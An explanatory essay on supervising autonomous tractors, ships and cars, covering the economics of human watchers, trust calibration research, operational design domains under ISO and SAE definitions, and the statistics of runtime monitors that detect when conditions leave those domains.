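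The person watching the machine also misses some blockages, although the calculation above assumed they catch every one. Tate quotes the observation that humans are "very, very bad at monitoring a task" when monitoring is all they do. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "automation abuse" for automating functions without due regard for the effect on people's performance, which makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation. Watching a tractor that steers itself, in case soil stops flowing between the shanks, sounds like that kind of role.

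Suppose the watcher catches only 80% of blockages, and that his catches also cost 100 dollars each. Blockages then cost 21.60 dollars an hour even with him there, and his labour brings the total to 51.60. Leaving now pays if the tractor detects more than about 49% of blockages. In general, with these figures, the machine's detection rate can be up to 31 percentage points lower than the person's before staying becomes the better choice.

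If one person remotely supervises four tractors, the labour costs 7.50 dollars an hour for each. Removing him then saves money only if the share of blockages the tractors detect is no more than about 8 percentage points below his. If he catches every blockage, the tractors would have to detect over 92% themselves.

Cheap remote supervision therefore makes fully unattended work harder to justify, unless the watcher's own catch rate falls as he divides his attention.

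### A quiet start can mislead

The argument concerns careful operators who know that their machine misses things, but a new owner may not know this. If blockages come at random, once in 50 hours on average, the chance of getting through the first 20 hours without one is about two in three. Until a blockage occurs, a tractor with no detection looks exactly like one with perfect detection, since both drive straight and neither raises an alarm. A farmer who watches for two long days and sees nothing wrong may well trust the tractor enough to go to bed on the third, and lose that trust only after finding a blockage it missed.

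Similarly, Shutske argues that a record of hours without an injury is only a start, and that a buyer should ask what the machine encountered in those hours, how its safety functions performed, and whether there were close calls. He suggests pooling such records anonymously by type of work and type of sensor. In the blocked-tool example, 20 hours without a stone would not show how the machine handles one.

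Knowing how the machine works also helps operators judge when to trust it. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a machine's performance from trust based on its process (how it operates) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A farmer who knows that no sensor measures the state of the tool won't take a night without alarms as evidence that the tool is clear.

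One result in Lee and See's review suggests that trusting people can supervise automation better than sceptical people. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they present this as a possibility to investigate.

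In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) examined what happens after people first see automation fail. They ran three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

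If farmers react like those students, a worthwhile tractor could quickly lose its owner's trust. A tractor that detects 90% of blockages is well above the break-even rate, but it has a 47% chance of missing at least one blockage in six. Nearly half of its owners would find a ruined strip in their first season, and some would go back to sitting in the cab, at a cost of $18.20 an hour. But the students were looking at slides, and a farmer with money at stake may weigh the tractor's gains and losses more carefully.

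### What seafarers say and what they do

*Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a presentation by Aalberg, a doctoral researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), reports a 2023 survey in which 2,016 Norwegian bridge officers gave the automated systems already on their ships an average trust score of 4.08 out of 5. Trust in increased autonomy averaged only 2.19 among nearly 7,000 seafarers of all kinds.

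The two scores come from different groups and different questions, so the gap between them supports the argument less than it seems to, even though it coincides with removing the person on watch. Officers responded to statements about existing systems, such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems", while seafarers responded to statements that autonomy would make seafaring safer. Someone who expects an autonomous ship to be as safe as today's ships, but no safer, would have to disagree with the statements about autonomy.

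The seafarers also explained their reasons in their own words. Aalberg and his colleague Trond Kongsvik analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), reports that these were a subsample of the 2,016 officers and that the analysis used a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same answers. Aalberg and Kongsvik identified 12 topics.

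Several of them match the argument closely. One officer wrote that today's systems have too many unreliable sensors to work without supervision. Another did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the "bad weather route" that crews use. This second officer feared a silent failure, in which the ship holds its planned course in a sea where a crew would have changed it.

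Officers also raised problems that no detector would solve, such as who would maintain the equipment and who would evacuate the passengers. Some worried that crews were already less alert because they expected an alarm for everything. Aalberg was surprised by how many were most concerned about losing their own skills. Missed conditions are therefore one of several sources of distrust, and the published examples don't show what share of the answers concerned them.

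Professional pride may be another source of distrust. Aalberg found that each additional point of professional commitment, on a five-point scale, was associated with 21% lower trust in autonomy, after controlling for age, experience, ship type and other factors. He argues that some of the mistrust may come from an unspoken worry that seamanship will matter less. If so, better detection would win over fewer officers than the argument implies. But the average commitment score was 4.67, so the estimate depends a good deal on the minority who were less committed.

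The same profession behaves rather differently on the water. Aalberg and colleagues spent nine days on highly automated car ferries on three Norwegian routes and interviewed about 30 crew members. The ferries have an auto-crossing system that follows a set route and adjusts course and speed to stay on it. It gives no collision warnings and takes no evasive action, so the crew must keep a full lookout. The researchers found that the crews trusted the system highly and sometimes relied on it too much. Their trust had grown with experience, and they judged the system by whether it sailed as they would have. One crew member valued it because it left everyone on the bridge free to concentrate on the lookout.

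The crews also used the system in a way its designers had not planned. As a ferry nears the dock, an alarm tells the navigator to take over, and if nobody does, the ferry makes an emergency stop at a fixed point. The safety procedures require the navigator to take over at any alarm, but in fog some crews deliberately ignored the docking alarm. The ferry stopped and held its position, and they used the time to study their surroundings before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilled adaptation or a drift into unsafe practice. Either way, the crews relied on an automatic stop whose time and place they knew in advance.

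The officers' stated distrust may still be sincere. They were relying on the ferry system while standing next to it, whereas the survey asked about ships that would sail with less human control. But companies and public authorities may go ahead with automation while many captains still distrust it, because the operator is often a shipping company rather than the captain. Norwegian SciTech News reports that the Norwegian Public Roads Administration required new ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing to run with minimal human intervention from autumn 2026.

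### Farmers, as manufacturers describe them

The argument should fit farming better, because a farmer usually owns the tractor, makes the decision and bears the loss if the ground is ruined. But the testimony from farming comes mainly from companies that sell the machines. Jackson reports that when farmers test CNH's autonomous tractors, their first instinct is to open the front camera view to see what the tractor "sees". She concludes that they can't completely let go yet.

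She does not say how many farmers did this or how long they kept watching. The front camera points away from the tool, so a farmer who checks it every ten minutes sees a clear field ahead and feels reassured, but cannot see the mound of soil behind. The checking takes up part of his evening and would not save the strip.

Jackson expects trust to grow in small steps. With CNH's automated headland turns, the operator first drives the turn at the edge of the field while the system records it and suggests improvements. The system makes the turn by itself only after the operator hands over control. This gives farmers good evidence about how the system handles turns. Lee and See would call the resulting trust functionally specific if it applied only to turns. The danger is that it spreads to functions the farmer has never seen tested.

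FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* covers an industry report from Hexagon, which makes positioning technology for such tractors. The report mentions farmers' scepticism, concerns about reliability, high prices, poor mobile coverage and a shortage of people who can maintain the machines. A farmer who doesn't buy a driverless tractor may be unable to afford one, so slow sales are weak evidence that buyers are put off by machines that miss degraded conditions. Ed Dennett, a marketing manager at the tractor maker Fendt, comes closest to the argument when he says that machines need to be "able to look after themselves".

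John Deere, also a manufacturer, gives an opposing account of a farmer who starts the tractor, goes home and sleeps until morning. Both accounts could be accurate. Some farmers may leave the machine alone because their soil has few stones, or because nothing has gone wrong overnight yet.

### Telling people why, and telling them when

Dzindolet and colleagues also tested a remedy for the loss of trust. When they told students why the aid might err, the students trusted it more and relied on it more, even after seeing its errors and even when the extra trust was unwarranted. An explanation can make an error seem understandable without making the next one less likely, so a dealer who explains convincingly why a tractor makes mistakes with stones could persuade a farmer to leave it alone when he ought to watch it.

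An explanation of this kind also gives the operator no information about current conditions. A farmer may know that wet soil causes blockages but not know, at two in the morning, whether the soil in the far corner is wet. Two experiments tested displays that give drivers this kind of current information.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator with a car that drove itself through snow. One group had a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope. On average, those drivers took control faster when they needed to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also reported less trust in the car than the drivers without the display.

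Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed some of their simulator drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time before a collision than those who were not shown the symbol. Unlike the Swedish drivers, they also gave the automation higher trust ratings.

Similar information lowered stated trust in one experiment and raised it in the other, while behaviour improved in both. Perhaps the Swedish drivers mainly learned that the car was worse in snow than they had assumed, while Beller's drivers mainly learned that the display would show when the car was having difficulty. A maker who measured only trust ratings would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two experiments about whether to fit the display.

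Results from a simulator may not carry over to a farm. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, then raised costs in clinical practice without improving detection. The researchers who designed the simulated snow could also make the cars' display match it, whereas a real tractor would have to detect from its own sensors that the soil had become too wet or that the tool had stopped clearing.

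## The operational design domain: stating where a machine may work

Someone has to set a soil moisture limit in the tractor's operational design domain (ODD) before the tractor can detect that the soil has become too wet.

The term comes from road vehicles. SAE International defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which the makers designed an automated driving system, or one feature of it. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and things that must be present or absent, such as pedestrians. An ODD in this sense records what the designers intended, not actual conditions or how well the machine performs.

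Other writers use the term differently. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, by Osborne and Hawkins, lists six definitions from the literature, one of which covers everything an automotive system can encounter on the road. The flooded road in San Antonio was in the Waymo car's ODD under that definition, because a car could come across it, but under SAE International's definition it was in the ODD only if Waymo had designed the car to cope with floods. Operators need the SAE definition because they want to know where they can leave the machine unsupervised.

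### What goes into an ODD

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), divides the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic signs, and includes drawbridges even though they open. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements cover whatever moves, including other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

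Whoever writes the ODD has to give an objective measure for each attribute. They also have to be careful with general terms, because including a broad attribute includes everything under it. For example, an ODD that lists rain without a limit also includes cloudbursts. If the vehicle can cope only with light rain, the ODD has to set a limit, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour.

A small ODD for the tractor might look like this, with invented limits:

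| Attribute | Limit | Group in ISO's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | At most 8° on dry soil, 4° on wet soil | Scenery |
| Visibility through dust | At least 50 m | Environmental conditions |
| Light | Daylight | Environmental conditions |
| People | None in the field | Dynamic elements |
| Position error | At most 5 cm | Unclear |

Even this short list needs more work. "Daylight" could mean that the sun is above the horizon or that the light at the camera exceeds some level, and during a thunderstorm the first can be true without the second. "None in the field" doesn't specify whether a neighbour leaning on the gate counts. Fifty metres of visibility might mean that the cameras can pick out a standing adult at that distance, or a child, which is harder. Position error doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups, because it depends on both the tractor's receiver and the satellites.

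Limits can also have a duration. ISO gives the example of an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. The tractor could have a similar allowance for dust, since its own dust cloud may drift past the cameras whenever it turns. The allowance would have to be short, because at 12 km/h the tractor covers nearly 7 m in two seconds.

### The conditions on the farm

The ODD is distinct from the conditions that actually exist. *OpenODD*, a concept paper from ASAM, an industry association developing a computer language for ODDs, calls those conditions the operational domain and treats confusing the two as a common misuse of terms.

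ISO also distinguishes the target operational domain, the set of conditions in which someone expects to use the machine, from the current operational domain, the conditions around the machine right now. For a farmer, the target domain is his own fields over the whole season. ISO is inconsistent about whether the target domain is usually larger or smaller than the ODD, but it clearly calls for extra safety measures when the target domain is larger.

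If the farm has a bank with a 12° slope, the target domain extends beyond the tractor's ODD. The farmer can find that out from a map before he buys the tractor, but he can't check in advance how dusty it will be on a given day.

A domain exit occurs when conditions stop satisfying the ODD while the machine is running. The tractor can exit its domain without crossing any boundary on the ground, for example when it is halfway down a 6° slope and rain turns the soil from dry to wet.

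### The same idea in set notation

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE International's definition leaves "operating condition" undefined and doesn't relate the ODD to the operational domain. The paper's alternative starts from attributes, each with a set of values that it can take. The operational domain (OD) is every possible combination of those values:

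OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here D₁ is the set of values for the first attribute, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. With three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and a yes-or-no attribute for pedestrians, there are six combinations. An ODD specification is a statement that is true of some combinations and false of others, and the ODD is the set of combinations for which it is true:

ODD = {c in OD : Spec(c) is true}

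If the specification is "motorway and no pedestrians", the ODD contains one of the six combinations. To check whether a vehicle is inside its ODD, one measures the current combination and tests whether it makes the specification true. Shakeri's full notation also attaches a time and a place to each combination.

This separates the ODD from the text that specifies it. The ODD can be an infinite set, since there are infinitely many slopes between 0° and 8°, but the text has to be short enough to write down. Putting the text into symbols also exposes small slips. The wording of Shakeri's example allows speeds up to 60 km/h, but the formula requires speeds below 60. The difference hardly matters on a motorway, but a computer applying the formula would treat a car doing exactly 60 as outside the ODD.

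### Limits that depend on each other

The tractor's slope limit is 8° on dry soil and 4° on wet soil. A list that gives each attribute its own fixed range can't express this. Suppose that the farmer's working hours are spread evenly over slopes from 0° to 8°, and that the soil is wet a quarter of the time, whatever the slope. The real limits then permit 87.5% of his hours. Three simpler rules compare with them as follows:

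| Rule | Hours wrongly permitted | Hours wrongly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8° on any soil | 12.5% | 0% |
| Up to 4° on any soil | 0% | 37.5% |
| Up to 8°, dry soil only | 0% | 12.5% |

With the 8° rule, the tractor spends one hour in eight on wet slopes that are too steep for it. The 4° rule avoids this, but the farmer loses more than a third of his hours. Banning work on wet soil is the best of the three rules, but it keeps the tractor off wet, level ground where it would work well.

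Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, although the paper's grammar can already handle this one. It allows "and" and "not", which are enough to write:

slope ≤ 8° and not (soil is wet and not (slope ≤ 4°))

On a wet 6° slope, the part in the outer brackets is true, so the whole rule is false and the slope is outside the ODD. ISO gives a similar example for roads, in which a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

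A limit that links two or more attributes is easy to write once someone has noticed that they interact. Finding these interactions is harder, because ten attributes form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, any of which might interact as slope and wetness do.

### A tractor inside its ODD with a blocked tool

The tractor with a rock in its tool can meet every condition in its ODD. The slope is gentle, the air is clear, it is noon, the field is empty and the guidance is accurate to an inch. A function that compared these conditions with the ODD would correctly report no domain exit, even while the tractor ruined the ground behind it.

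The ODD does not cover the blockage because it lists mostly features of the surroundings. Shakeri defines the operational domain as attributes of the physical surroundings, though the worked example also includes the vehicle's own speed. ISO counts the vehicle among the dynamic elements, and its standard has an optional annex on "operational design conditions", which include aspects internal to the vehicle. A maker could therefore add the state of the tool.

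Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, come closer to the problem. Two of them work for CLAAS E-Systems, part of a farm machinery maker, and their framework adds a category for the farm work itself. Each entry has a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, a stubble field becomes a cultivated field when a cultivator passes over it. They treat flows inside a machine, such as grain moving through a combine harvester, separately. Soil caught between the shanks of a tool doesn't fit neatly into either category.

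But the blockage shows in the ground behind the tool. If that ground doesn't look cultivated, the expected change hasn't happened, whatever the reason. Filming the soil pattern behind the plough, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, would check this.

Felske and colleagues also suggest dividing an ODD into parts, such as one for driving and one for controlling the implement. The blocked tractor would then be inside its driving domain but outside its implement domain. This distinction would be useful because the tractor could still drive to the edge of the field, with the tool raised, to wait for help.

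Whether a machine can work safely can also depend on the combination of its own state and its surroundings. Osborne and Hawkins describe a reduced domain, in which a system can carry on safely under restrictions. Earlier work by Colwell and colleagues considered only changes in the system. Osborne and Hawkins build on it by adding changes in the environment and combinations of the two. For example, a tractor that has lost one of its two front cameras might still be fit to work slowly in clear air but not in dust.

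### A list that nobody can finish

Even with the tool added to the ODD, other factors may still be missing. Shakeri mentions that Koopman and Fratrik proposed a comprehensive list of factors, including terrain and environmental conditions, and several standards bodies have published their own lists. But even a longer list includes only what someone thought of. ASAM cites a comment in a British standard, PAS 1883, that a list of ODD attributes can never be exhaustive.

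Open ground makes the problem worse. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, argues that even a simple off-road environment can require a vast set of rules because conditions combine in so many ways. The grip of the ground, for instance, can change over a single day without being easy to perceive. The paper concludes that current ODD methods aren't yet advanced enough for such places. Fraunhofer IESE has an interest in that conclusion, because it is developing an alternative in which the machine predicts what it should perceive and treats a lasting mismatch as a sign of trouble.

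One response is to aim for completeness relative to a fixed list of attributes, rather than absolute completeness. ASAM proposes that every ODD place each attribute on such a list inside or outside its limits. Attributes that the ODD doesn't mention then need a default. A permissive default allows them, and a restrictive default excludes them. If a maker forgets about snow, the tractor is allowed to work in it only under the permissive default.

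Felske and colleagues make the ODD as a whole restrictive by default, but once the ODD mentions an attribute, everything under that attribute is allowed unless a further limit narrows it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, guard against omissions differently, with a template for writing ODDs in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software. Some entries in the template, such as which side of the road the vehicle drives on, have no default value, so whoever writes the ODD has to fill them in.

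These methods help only with attributes on the underlying list. If "soil caught in the tool" isn't on it, neither default covers the blockage and no template prompts anyone to think of it. A maker also can't forbid every unnamed condition, because some unnamed condition always holds and the tractor would never start.

Osborne and Hawkins reject the exhaustive list for a different reason: most of its detail has no effect on safety. They would begin with a rough description and add detail only when the safety analysis requires it. Moisture, for example, might matter because it makes the ground slippery or because it fogs a lens, and the designers can't know which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera.

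This approach gives a shorter, more relevant list, but it depends on the analysts thinking of the hazard. They would very likely think of a blocked tool, but are less likely to think of something that happens once in ten thousand hours.

### Choosing the numbers

In hazard analysis, engineers start from a possible harm and work back to a limit. Suppose the makers decide that the tractor must be able to brake from 20 km/h within 8 m, so that it doesn't run into a ditch or a person at the bottom of a slope. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the greatest deceleration available is

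a = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ measures the grip between the tyres and the soil. If μ is 0.35 on dry soil, an 8° slope allows a deceleration of about 2.0 m/s² and the tractor needs 7.6 m to stop. If rain lowers μ to 0.28, the same slope allows only 1.4 m/s² and the distance grows to 11.4 m. On a wet 4° slope it is back to 7.5 m.

So a single safety requirement can produce both of the tractor's slope limits. The grip figures are invented, and a maker would have to measure them on real soils. The formula also leaves out the tool, which slows the tractor when it is in the ground and adds weight if the tractor carries it when raised.

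Engineers can also find limits by imagining specific situations. Felske and colleagues start with a tractor that cultivates stubble anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as there is no rain, snow or hail, then check this ODD against a series of situations. A field in the foothills of the Austrian Alps leads them to limit the slope to 10%, or about 6°. A snow-covered field leads them to exclude snow and frozen ground, and a foggy one in Denmark leads them to require 50 m of visibility. Collecting data on every condition in Europe would be too complex, so they narrow the area to Germany. These are constructed examples, not tests of a real tractor, but they show how quickly a broad ODD narrows when engineers check it against specific situations.

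In one scene, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden behind crop residue. Felske and colleagues suppose that the software might mistake someone 2 m tall for a tree, so they exclude people of that height from the ODD. The ODD then no longer covers the case, but a tall neighbour can still walk up to the tractor, and software that mistakes him for a tree can't report that he is there. Such a limit works only if someone can enforce it without relying on the software, for example with a fence.

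A third source of limits is the record of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this and tried it on data from experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. They treat each recorded state as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, they combine the values of these functions, α₁(x) to α_N(x), into an overall affinity:

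α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If only two recorded points are close enough to matter, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new state counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold by holding some records back and choosing a value that should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar records, such as 10%. If they have examples of states outside the ODD, they narrow the nearby bells until the affinity at every example is below a low ceiling.

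For the tractor, this could reproduce the link between slope and wetness without anyone writing a rule, if the farmer's records include steep dry ground and gentle wet ground but no steep wet ground. A cruder method, which draws the tightest convex boundary around all the records, would accept some steep wet ground. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods by removing one region from the aircraft data. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in the missing region, while their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once they gave it examples of what to exclude.

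Their main test used 622,110 recorded states for a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending and 385,925 for one that turns. They already knew the true ODD for both systems, so they could compare the derived one with it. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the true ODD, compared with 79% of all test states for the first system and 74% for the second. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the method accepted only 59% of the states inside the true ODD for the first system and 46% for the second.

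Most of these misses came from parts of the permitted space that were missing from the records. The 10% applies only to states like those in the records, whereas the test states covered the whole space. Limits of this kind would seldom let a tractor work where it shouldn't, but they might keep it out of a suitable field because nobody had driven it there before.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If the tractor dragged a mound of soil on several nights last season, those nights are in the records, and the derived ODD will include them unless somebody has marked them as failures.

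### When a learned model finds different things difficult

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that a domain described in human terms suits machine learning. People list rain and fog because they make driving hard for people. A neural network processes arrays of numbers and may have trouble under quite different conditions. For example, an image-recognition program labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. A list of weather conditions and road types would not have excluded that scene. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

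Ryan and McDermid worry that makers will gain false confidence by refining the human description while the model's weak points lie elsewhere. They propose probing the trained model to find where it actually works, then translating the gaps into terms that safety engineers can use. More training would follow only where a gap was dangerous and nothing else in the system could compensate. They are unsure how feasible this is.

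The objection also applies to an ODD derived from data, because people still choose the dimensions. If they choose slope and soil moisture, no number of records will show that the cameras fail on a certain pattern of shadow.

The human description is still necessary, because a farmer can act on a limit of 50 m visibility but not on a limit on the activity of one unit in a neural network. ISO likewise requires an ODD that its users can understand. The example of the tall neighbour suggests how the two kinds of description can be connected, since a supposed weakness in the software became a limit in plain words. Weaknesses that nobody has found or can put into words need another method, such as comparing each input with the model's training data.

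### What the farmer can do with the list

Before he buys the tractor, the farmer can use the ODD to mark the fields that are steeper than 8° and work out how much of October his soil is usually wet. The ODD also limits the tractor to daylight, which rules out what he most wanted, a tractor that works while he sleeps. A claim that a machine works in all conditions, like the one Elon Musk made for Tesla's software, gives an owner no such limits to check.

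He can also add limits of his own, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off fast roads likely to flood. If one of his fields is full of stones, he can leave it out or stay with the tractor there.

An ODD also divides responsibility. In Felske and colleagues' account of ASAM's proposal, the manufacturer has to supply the ODD and the operator has to keep the system within it. That is reasonable for slope, which the farmer can look up, but much less so for dust in a far field while he is at home. If the tractor doesn't measure the dust, he can't carry out his duty without going back to watch, and the ODD protects the manufacturer more than it helps the farmer.

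Declaring a limit of 8° doesn't prove that the tractor can work on slopes up to 8°. Someone has to test it on slopes of 7° and 8° with the tool in the ground. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to start. Unless the tractor measures soil moisture as it works, it will continue down the 6° slope when the rain begins, just as it would without an ODD.

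## Detecting that a measured limit has been crossed

To stop when rain wets the slope, the tractor needs an ODD monitor, which compares present conditions with the ODD and declares a domain exit. ISO's standard on writing an ODD excludes requirements for monitoring one, but it gives reasons for having a monitor. An automated vehicle needs the comparison to decide when to stop or hand over, and it needs to foresee a boundary early enough to act. According to ISO, a safety operator or dispatcher can make the comparison during trials. A farmer who did so couldn't sleep while the tractor worked.

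According to Fraunhofer's *Narrow frame provides safety*, a fallback prepared in advance can deal safely with an exit from the ODD, provided the system detects the exit reliably. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes ODD monitoring from traditional safety monitoring, which checks for dangerous states directly. On the tractor, a traditional safety monitor might check the distance to a person, while an ODD monitor checks whether the air is clear enough for the cameras to find the person.

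### From a reading to a declared exit

The tractor's ODD requires 50 m of visibility through dust. Suppose its makers also let it work at half speed, 6 km/h, when dust cuts visibility to between 30 and 50 m.

The monitor first has to estimate visibility, which a camera can't measure directly. One method is to look for objects at known distances, such as fence posts. If the camera can detect a post at 30 m but not the next one at 40 m, visibility is between 30 and 40 m.

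The monitor should store the uncertainty, including that gap, with the estimate. It should also store the time of the reading, because a tractor at 6 km/h moves nearly 17 m in ten seconds and may then be in different air. In the middle of a large field there may be no posts in view, and the monitor should then report "unknown" rather than the last good value. The Royal Majesty's receiver kept supplying positions in the usual format after it had lost the satellites. When nobody is watching the machine, it is safer to treat an unknown value as outside the ODD.

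The system then compares the measurement with the limit. This is simple for visibility, but the slope rule requires simultaneous readings of slope and soil moisture, because the limit is 8° on dry soil and 4° on wet soil. A small error in the moisture reading can therefore halve or double the permitted slope.

### What a margin costs

Suppose the visibility estimate is right on average, with errors that follow a normal distribution and have a standard deviation of 5 m. If the monitor declares an exit whenever the estimate falls below 30 m, it will miss half the cases in which the true visibility is exactly 30 m, since half the estimates will be too high. To miss only 5% of them, the makers need a threshold *T* that 95% of the estimates fall below:

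T = 30 + 1.645 × 5 ≈ 38.2 m

In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Thicker dust is easier to detect. At a true visibility of 25 m, a single reading misses the exit from the operational design domain only about 0.4% of the time.

The margin also stops the tractor in air that its ODD permits. At a true 40 m, about 36% of readings fall below 38.2 m. What this costs over a season depends on how often the air is moderately dusty. Say that in 100 hours of dry-weather work the visibility is below 30 m for 4 hours, spread evenly between 30 m and 50 m for 20 hours, and much better for the other 76. The ODD then permits 96 hours, and the tractor loses some of them:

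| Standard deviation of the estimate | Threshold | Chance of missing a true 30 m | Permitted hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 30.0 m | 50% | 2.0 |
| 5 m | 38.2 m | 5% | 8.3 |
| 5 m | 41.6 m | 1% | 11.5 |
| 2 m | 33.3 m | 5% | 3.3 |

With the 38 m threshold, the farmer loses about six more hours in a hundred than with no margin. A better sensor recovers most of that time, and the farmer can compare its price with the value of five hours' work. The table's figures are for a tractor that restarts as soon as a reading allows. The losses are larger if each stop lasts until someone answers the phone.

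### Flicker and early warning

At a true visibility of 45 m, about 9% of readings fall below the 38.2 m threshold. With one reading a second and independent errors, the monitor would signal an exit about every 11 seconds, even though visibility is well within the limit.

Designers can prevent this by requiring a low reading to persist. If the monitor waits for five low readings in a row, it gives a false alarm at 45 m about once in 59 hours. But this rule raises the chance of a miss above 5%. At a true 30 m, all five readings are low with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so in nearly a quarter of cases the monitor takes more than five seconds to raise an alarm. Averaging the five readings works better, because the average has a standard deviation of only 2.2 m and designers can lower the threshold to 33.7 m while keeping the chance of a miss at 5%.

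Both rules depend on the errors being independent. If the same mistake affects all five readings, neither waiting nor averaging removes it.

After a stop, the monitor also needs a higher limit for starting again, such as 45 m sustained for a minute. Otherwise the tractor would stop and start every few seconds in a drifting dust cloud.

The monitor may also have to declare an exit before it happens. If visibility is falling by 1 m a second and the tractor needs ten seconds to raise the tool and stop, it has to begin at about 48 m to finish before the estimate reaches 38 m. Slope is easier to predict, because the tractor can look up the ground ahead on a map. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes recent research as moving toward monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before its performance becomes unsafe. Prediction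 from a trend won't help when a gust surrounds the tractor with dust within a second, and the tractor then has to stop safely in conditions outside its operating limits.

### When dust blinds the sensor that measures it

The margin calculation assumed that errors scatter evenly around the true value, but dust can violate that assumption. A low layer might hide a person standing in the stubble while the camera still picks out the top of a distant silo, and software that relied on the silo would report good visibility. If the estimate were 10 m too high on average in such conditions, the monitor with the 38.2 m threshold would miss the exit 64% of the time instead of 5% when the true visibility is 30 m.

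The monitor assesses the camera's view using the camera's own images, as Tesla's degradation detection has to do with glare. Those images can be misleading in the conditions the monitor is meant to detect.

One remedy is to add a second kind of sensor. Suppose the camera misses 5% of exits from the operational design domain, a separate dust sensor on the tractor's roof misses 10%, and the tractor stops if either reports an exit. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.5% of exits. But if both miss 2% of exits for a common reason, such as a dust layer too low for either to register, the combined miss rate is about 2.2%, more than four times as high. The makers can't determine the combined rate by testing the two sensors separately.

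The same weather can impair sensors that work on different principles. Waymo's cars use three types of sensor, including one based on lasers, and heavy rain can scatter the laser light, according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026). Even a perfect view of a puddle's surface wouldn't show its depth, and Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, a regular Waymo passenger, told the station that the cars struggle to estimate it.

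Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, take a different approach and calculate how far a lidar, a laser range sensor, can detect objects at a given intensity of rain. They then look for the highest speed at which the car could still stop within that distance, *D*:

D = (v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a

Here *v* is the speed, ρ the car's response time, *a* its maximum possible acceleration before it responds, μ the grip of the road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a grip of 0.5 (illustrative values), a detection distance of 60 m allows a speed of about 76 km/h. If rain halves the distance to 30 m, the limit falls to about 50 km/h. Yu and colleagues also lower the grip as the water on the road gets deeper, and cap the speed below that at which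 the tyres would start to float.

This speed limit is based on how well the sensor works in rain, whereas most bad-weather speed limits, Yu and colleagues note, are based on how far people can see. Measuring the rain with a gauge also avoids depending on the sensor that the rain degrades. That dependence returns if the car estimates the rain from its own lidar data, as one earlier method they cite does.

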